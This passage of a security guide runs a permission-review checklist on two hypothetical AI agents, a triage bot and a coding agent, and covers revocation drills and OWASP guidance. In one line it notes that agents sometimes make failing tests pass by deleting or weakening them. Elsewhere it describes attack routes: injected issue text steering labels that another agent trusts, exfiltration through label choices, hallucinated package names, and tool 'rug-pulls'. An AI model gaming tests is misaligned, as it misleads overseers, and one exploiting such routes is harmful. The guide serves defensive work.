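| 2. Identity and credential | Ana's classic personal token | Stop | GITHUB_TOKEN, which ends with each job |
| 3. Who can start it | Anyone who opens an issue | Stop, because of the token | Still anyone |
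| 4. Text it reads | New issues, other projects' issues and any linked web page | Stop, because nobody has listed the authors | The new issue and the public files in `calendar` |
| 5. Tools and declared permissions | Reads every company repository; uses the web; requests any label and five comments | Stop | Reads `calendar`; requests up to two of four labels |
| 6. Effective authority | One label marks issues as safe for another agent | Stop | None of the four labels grants trust |
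| 7. Secrets and environment | The agent runs in a container, with all credentials outside | Pass | Unchanged |
| 8. Outputs and egress | Writes free text on a public page | Stop | Writes labels; a script posts fixed replies |
| 9. Approvals and irreversible actions | A comment could publish private code | Stop | A maintainer can reverse a wrong label |
| 10. Logs | The comments carry Ana's name, although she started nothing | Stop | Each label leads to a run and to the issue that started it |
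| 11. Revocation | Revoking the token would break Ana's other scripts | Stop | Ana can disable the workflow; Ben has rehearsed it |
| 12. Reopening | No end date | Stop | Expires after 90 days |

A reviewer who read only the workflow file would have missed the second item. The file lists read access to one repository and doesn't mention a token. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, as it stood in February 2026, a workflow that names no token uses a secret called `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN` if one exists and `GITHUB_TOKEN` otherwise. In this example, the departed engineer had stored Ana's token as `GH_AW_GITHUB_TOKEN` for an earlier project and had also given it to the agent's reading tools. The file's `permissions` entry doesn't limit a personal token, so the reviewer has to find out which token the run receives.

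The first configuration combined strangers' text, private code and public comments, as in GitLost. Removing the personal token cuts off access to the private code, which alone would satisfy the combination rule. The team also removes free-text comments because the job doesn't need them. Magpie's maintainers likewise reply to people who report vulnerabilities only with prepared templates. In `calendar`, a conventional script checks every hour for the labels `needs-version` and `needs-steps` and posts the matching request. The other two labels are `bug` and `question`.

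A run can now end in only 11 ways: with no label, one of four labels, or one of six pairs of labels. An attacker with complete control of the agent could therefore convey at most log₂ 11 (about 3.5) bits per run through the labels, and the agent has no private data to convey.

The sixth item fails because of the label `ready-for-agent`. Another agent repairs bugs in `calendar`, and its integrity filter raises an issue to `approved` when the issue carries that label. If the triage agent could add the label, a stranger might persuade it to label the stranger's own issue, and the repair agent would then treat the issue as vetted. A test might show that the filter ignores labels added by other programs, but the team leaves the label off the triage agent's list either way, since triage doesn't need it.

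The final permissions are:

| Component | Access to `calendar` | Limit in its code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `contents: read`, `issues: read` | None; assume an attacker controls it |
| Labelling job | `issues: write` | Adds up to two of the four labels |
| Reply script | `issues: write` | Posts one of two fixed texts, once for each issue |

The `issues: write` permission would also let the last two components edit and close issues. Only their code limits them to labels and fixed replies, and the team can read and test that code.

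Strangers can still get the agent to mislabel issues, and anyone who opens hundreds of issues can run up the company's model bill. The worst plausible mistake is a `question` label on a report of a serious vulnerability, which might then wait for weeks. Ana accepts the risk provided that a maintainer reads the titles of all new issues every working day.

### A coding agent with a package registry

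The second agent works in the private repository `billing`. It fixes bugs and updates libraries, which it downloads from the company's package registry, a server that stores software packages. The repository also produces a package, `invoice-format`, whose newest version `website` and two other products install automatically.

| Item | First configuration | Result | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
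| 1. Purpose and owner | "Does what the team asks"; Ben owns it | Stop | Repairs bugs and updates libraries in `billing`; Ben owns it and Ana is his deputy |
| 2. Identity and credential | A machine account that also publishes releases | Stop | Its own GitHub App, with a user access token for each requester |
| 3. Who can start it | Anyone in a company chat channel | Stop | People who can write to `billing` |
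| 4. Text it reads | Issues with customers' emails copied in, web pages and package documentation | Stop | The requester's task, the code, and documentation for approved packages |
| 5. Tools and declared permissions | Writes to 14 repositories and publishes packages | Stop | Writes to `billing` and downloads packages |
| 6. Effective authority | The test job can publish, so the agent's code can reach three other products | Stop | The test job can only download |
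| 7. Secrets and environment | Long-lived tokens sit beside the code | Stop | Programs outside the sandbox hold the credentials |
| 8. Outputs and egress | Open internet access | Stop | The runtime, the model service and a package mirror |
| 9. Approvals and irreversible actions | The requester can merge, and each merge publishes a package | Stop | A second engineer approves each merge and each release |
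| 10. Logs | A separate server keeps full session logs with the requester's name | Pass | The log also records the model version |
| 11. Revocation | Closing the account would stop all releases | Stop | The team can stop the agent alone, and has rehearsed it |
| 12. Reopening | The supplier replaces the model without notice | Stop | The team fixes the model version and reviews changes |

A user access token settles two checklist items. The intersection rule keeps the agent within the requester's own rights, and Ben can't approve work he asked for, because GitHub records him as its author. The company still has to require an approval on the main branch.

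The most serious failure in this configuration came from the test job. An engineer had copied its settings from the release job, including a token that could publish `invoice-format`. The test job ran any code the agent had committed to a branch. A harmful change could therefore have reached `website` before anyone read it, much as an altered cache could have reached Cline's releases. The agent's GitHub permissions do not show this route.

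To close this gap, the team gives the test job a token that can only download packages. A separate release job builds from the main branch, uses no files left by other jobs, and waits for an engineer's approval. The team treats publishing as irreversible because a product may install a bad version before anyone can withdraw it.

The release job still runs build scripts from the main branch, and the agent can propose changes to those scripts. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends extra review of files that run automatically during a build, installation or deployment, such as workflow files, container definitions and the scripts section of a JavaScript package. It also warns that agents sometimes make a failing test pass by deleting or weakening it. In `billing`, an engineer who maintains the release process must approve changes to any of these files or to existing tests.

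Downloading packages is also risky because models sometimes suggest ones that don't exist, and attackers register harmful packages under the invented names. GitHub has Copilot cloud agent check each new dependency against a database of known malware and serious flaws before it finishes a pull request, but the database may not yet list a package that an attacker registered yesterday. OWASP therefore recommends a minimum age for packages and a list of approved ones, and treats a package less than 30 days old as suspicious. Magpie's tools for isolating agents wait seven days before they accept new dependency versions. A delay gives others time to discover a harmful release, but it also holds back security fixes, so the team needs a way to make exceptions.

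The company's mirror serves only approved packages and rejects requests for any others without forwarding them to a public registry. This matters because a package request also sends information to whoever receives it.

| Component | GitHub | Package registry |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's sandbox | No credential | No credential; downloads through the mirror |
| Runtime | `contents: write`, `pull_requests: write` and `issues: read` in `billing`, within the requester's rights | None |
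| Test job | `contents: read` | Download approved packages |
| Release job | `contents: read` | Publish `invoice-format` |

The app has no `workflows`, `secrets` or `administration` permission. As in the date-field repair, the runtime checks the branch name before it saves anything, and protection on the main branch applies if that check fails.

The largest remaining risk is a flaw that looks like ordinary code and gets past the second engineer. An approved package could also turn harmful in a later version, after the waiting period. The company that runs the model receives private code from `billing`. No GitHub permission controls this, so the team has to settle by contract what the company may keep.

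### What should reopen a review

GitHub asks for a new approval when an app requests more permissions. Many changes to an agent don't affect its permissions, so the team has to watch for those changes itself.

| Event | Why it matters | Items to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Past behaviour is weaker evidence for the new one | 3, 4, 8 and 9, with the same tests |
| New prompt or rules file | The job may have changed | 1, 4 and 5 |
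| New tool, or a changed description of an old one | It may add reach, text or a way out | 4 to 8 |
| New trigger | Other people may be able to start the agent | 3, 4 and 8 |
| New repository | It brings other authors, data and workflows | All |
| Another program starts to use the agent's output | Effective authority grows although the agent is the same | 6, 8 and 9 |
| The owner leaves or changes jobs | Nobody may notice the other events | 1, 10 and 11 |
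| An incident, or the expiry date | The old answers may be wrong | All |

A team that keeps prompts, tool lists and rules files in the repository can require a reviewer for each change to them. For outside tools, the team needs to store a copy of the descriptions and automatically compare it with the current ones, because an MCP server's owner can alter a tool after the team has approved it, which OWASP calls a "rug-pull". A partner company's agent is harder to watch, since the partner chooses the model and prompt. The customer can ask for a contract term that requires notice of changes, and rely on the expiry date for changes the partner doesn't report.

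The `stop-after` setting in GitHub Agentic Workflows makes a workflow expire a chosen time after compilation. The `calendar` team sets it to 90 days, so the agent stops then unless someone recompiles the workflow. However, that person can recompile it without repeating the review.

Each review should produce tests that the next one can reuse. Before publishing their threat model, Apache Magpie's maintainers checked how a draft would have classified about 40 past issues, code changes and scanner alerts. Three of the draft's claims were so broad that they would have ruled out problems the project had fixed, so the maintainers narrowed them. They checked the fixed problems again when they revised the threat model in November 2026. A permission team could keep a file of past mistakes and harmless test injections to run after every model change, but passing these tests wouldn't justify wider permissions.

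### Rehearsing revocation

Revocation often fails without anyone noticing. Aembit's *OWASP’s Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them* cites a finding by the security company GitGuardian that 64% of secrets exposed as far back as 2022 still worked in early 2026. Both companies sell products in this field, and the figure covers leaked secrets in general, not agents' credentials. The finding is consistent with what happened at Cline, where the maintainers deleted the wrong token and believed they had finished.

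In *You go now! No trouble!*, Detsika, Jagusch and colleagues compared advice from three standards bodies on removing departing employees' access and interviewed 15 professionals responsible for the process. They found that the standards gave limited practical guidance. An agent may hold credentials for several services, and no personnel department gives notice when it is no longer in use.

A drill for an agent could follow these steps:

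1. List every credential that can act for the agent, including refresh tokens, private keys, registry tokens and credentials that the team has replaced.
2. For each one, choose a harmless request that works only with a valid credential, and confirm that it succeeds. Reading a public file is a poor test, because that needs no credential.
3. Have someone other than the owner revoke access from the written instructions, and note how long it takes.
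4. Repeat the same requests immediately with the old credentials. Each should fail because the service rejects the credential. A network error or a missing permission doesn't count.
5. Try to obtain new access with the old refresh token and private key, and try every trigger.
6. Note which other programs stopped working, then issue new credentials and destroy the copies used in the test.

The fourth step has to happen quickly because an installation token expires after an hour. A request that fails two hours later may show only that the token has expired.

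GITHUB_TOKEN expires when its job ends, so the `calendar` team rehearses differently. Ben starts a long test run, disables the workflow and checks whether the run stops too. If it doesn't, the written instructions need a step to cancel it. He then opens an issue from an outside account and confirms that nothing starts. Ana revokes the personal token from the first configuration and checks that it no longer works, because replacing a token in the settings doesn't disable the old one.

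If Ben withdraws his authorisation for the `billing` agent, the app can still act for Ana. In an emergency, an administrator therefore suspends the whole app, and the team tests both users' tokens in the drill. The registry's credentials belong to another system, so the team revokes and tests those separately.

Revoking the credentials also leaves the agent's earlier work in place. The instructions should include steps to hold the agent's open pull requests, stop jobs that use its branches, and clear caches and saved notes it could have altered.

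### Comparison with published guidance

OWASP has several documents on this subject. The cheat sheet lists what developers should do and avoid. Another document ranks the risks of agentic applications. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) pair most of these risks with an incident, and their example for supply-chain weaknesses is the attack on GitHub's MCP server. A third document ranks the risks of non-human identities, which are service accounts, access keys and other credentials that belong to programs. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, counts AI agents among these identities. He explains that contributors from five security companies ranked the risks by how easily attackers could exploit them, how bad the worst case would be, how common they are and how hard they are to detect. The order therefore depends on expert judgement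 as well as breach data.

The table's middle column gives the closest entries from the two ranked lists. The identity risk names follow the translation *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*.

| Item | Cheat sheet | Agentic and identity lists | Magpie's threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and owner | A human owner for each change | Improper offboarding | The operator who runs the agent |
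| 2. Identity and credential | Short-lived credentials for each task | Identity and privilege abuse; long-lived secrets; identity reuse | Adopters set scopes and rotation |
| 3. Who can start it | Warns that pull requests can trigger agents | No close entry | The operator, an installed hook, or Magpie's own automated jobs |
| 4. Text it reads | All repository content is untrusted | Goal hijack; memory and context poisoning | Twelve classes of input, each with a trust level |
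| 5. Tools and declared permissions | Approved tools with fixed definitions | Tool misuse; overprivileged identities | A closed catalogue for some operations |
| 6. Effective authority | Build files and automated review agents | Cascading failures | Programs outside the sandbox distrust what the agent writes |
| 7. Secrets and environment | A sandbox without developer credentials | Unexpected code execution; secret leakage | A sandbox that hides credential files |
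| 8. Outputs and egress | Network limits and cleaned output | No close entry | Approved hosts; an operator confirms publication |
| 9. Approvals and irreversible actions | A developer approves each merge | Human-agent trust exploitation | An operator confirms every change of state |
| 10. Logs | Approver, tool and model version | No close entry | A tracker comment for each change in an issue's state |
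| 11. Revocation | None | Improper offboarding | Left to adopters |
| 12. Reopening | Review of changed rules files and tools | Periodic recertification, under improper offboarding | A list of triggers and planned audits |

The cheat sheet and Magpie agree on the main points. Both treat outside text as untrusted, call for narrow credentials, and rely on a sandbox and network limits as well as the model's instructions. Magpie's maintainers also warn that data can still leave through an approved website, which is why the checklist includes checking who can read each destination.

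The two agents differ in who is expected to check their work. Magpie runs on a maintainer's own computer, and its threat model calls that maintainer the final defence. It assumes that the maintainer reads each proposed action, and notes that approving everything makes a supervised agent autonomous. The low refusal rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts makes this assumption risky for a busy team. The `billing` review requires fewer approvals, but a second person must give the most important ones.

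The documents also differ on the status of agents. The cheat sheet advises developers to treat AI "as a tool, not a colleague", while the identity list puts agents beside service accounts. A team can follow both. The `billing` agent has its own GitHub App so that administrators can limit and stop it, and the engineers who request and approve a change are still responsible for that change.

The identity list is the most useful of the four on revocation. Its first entry is improper offboarding, and The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) reports that more than half of organisations have no formal process for removing non-human identities. *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), a revision of that entry, separates three cases: an identity that nobody uses any more, one whose owner has left, and one whose credentials a departing employee has seen. The first triage configuration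 had the second problem, an identity whose owner had left. The revision recommends that every identity have an owner and that teams periodically confirm they still need it.

The revised entry, the cheat sheet, Magpie's threat model and OWASP's announcement of the agentic list don't call for proof that a revoked credential has stopped working. None of them treats a change in the model's behaviour as a reason to repeat a permission review. Magpie comes closest, because a change to its register of approved models triggers a revision, but that register controls which models may see private messages. None describes how to follow an agent's output from one system to the next until no new systems turn up, although Magpie applies the idea at the edge of its sandbox. The cheat sheet requires a developer's approval but doesn't require it to come from someone other than the requester.

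Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security* objects to this approach, arguing that the industry doesn't need another checklist. It proposes tying access to an intended outcome, making trust expire by default, and revoking access automatically when an identity behaves unusually. Expiry is easy to adopt, and both reviews include it. Automatic revocation would suit the triage agent, because a request for a fifth label is clearly abnormal. It is harder for the `billing` agent, which may edit different files and run different commands in every task, so its team would first have to decide what counts as unusual.
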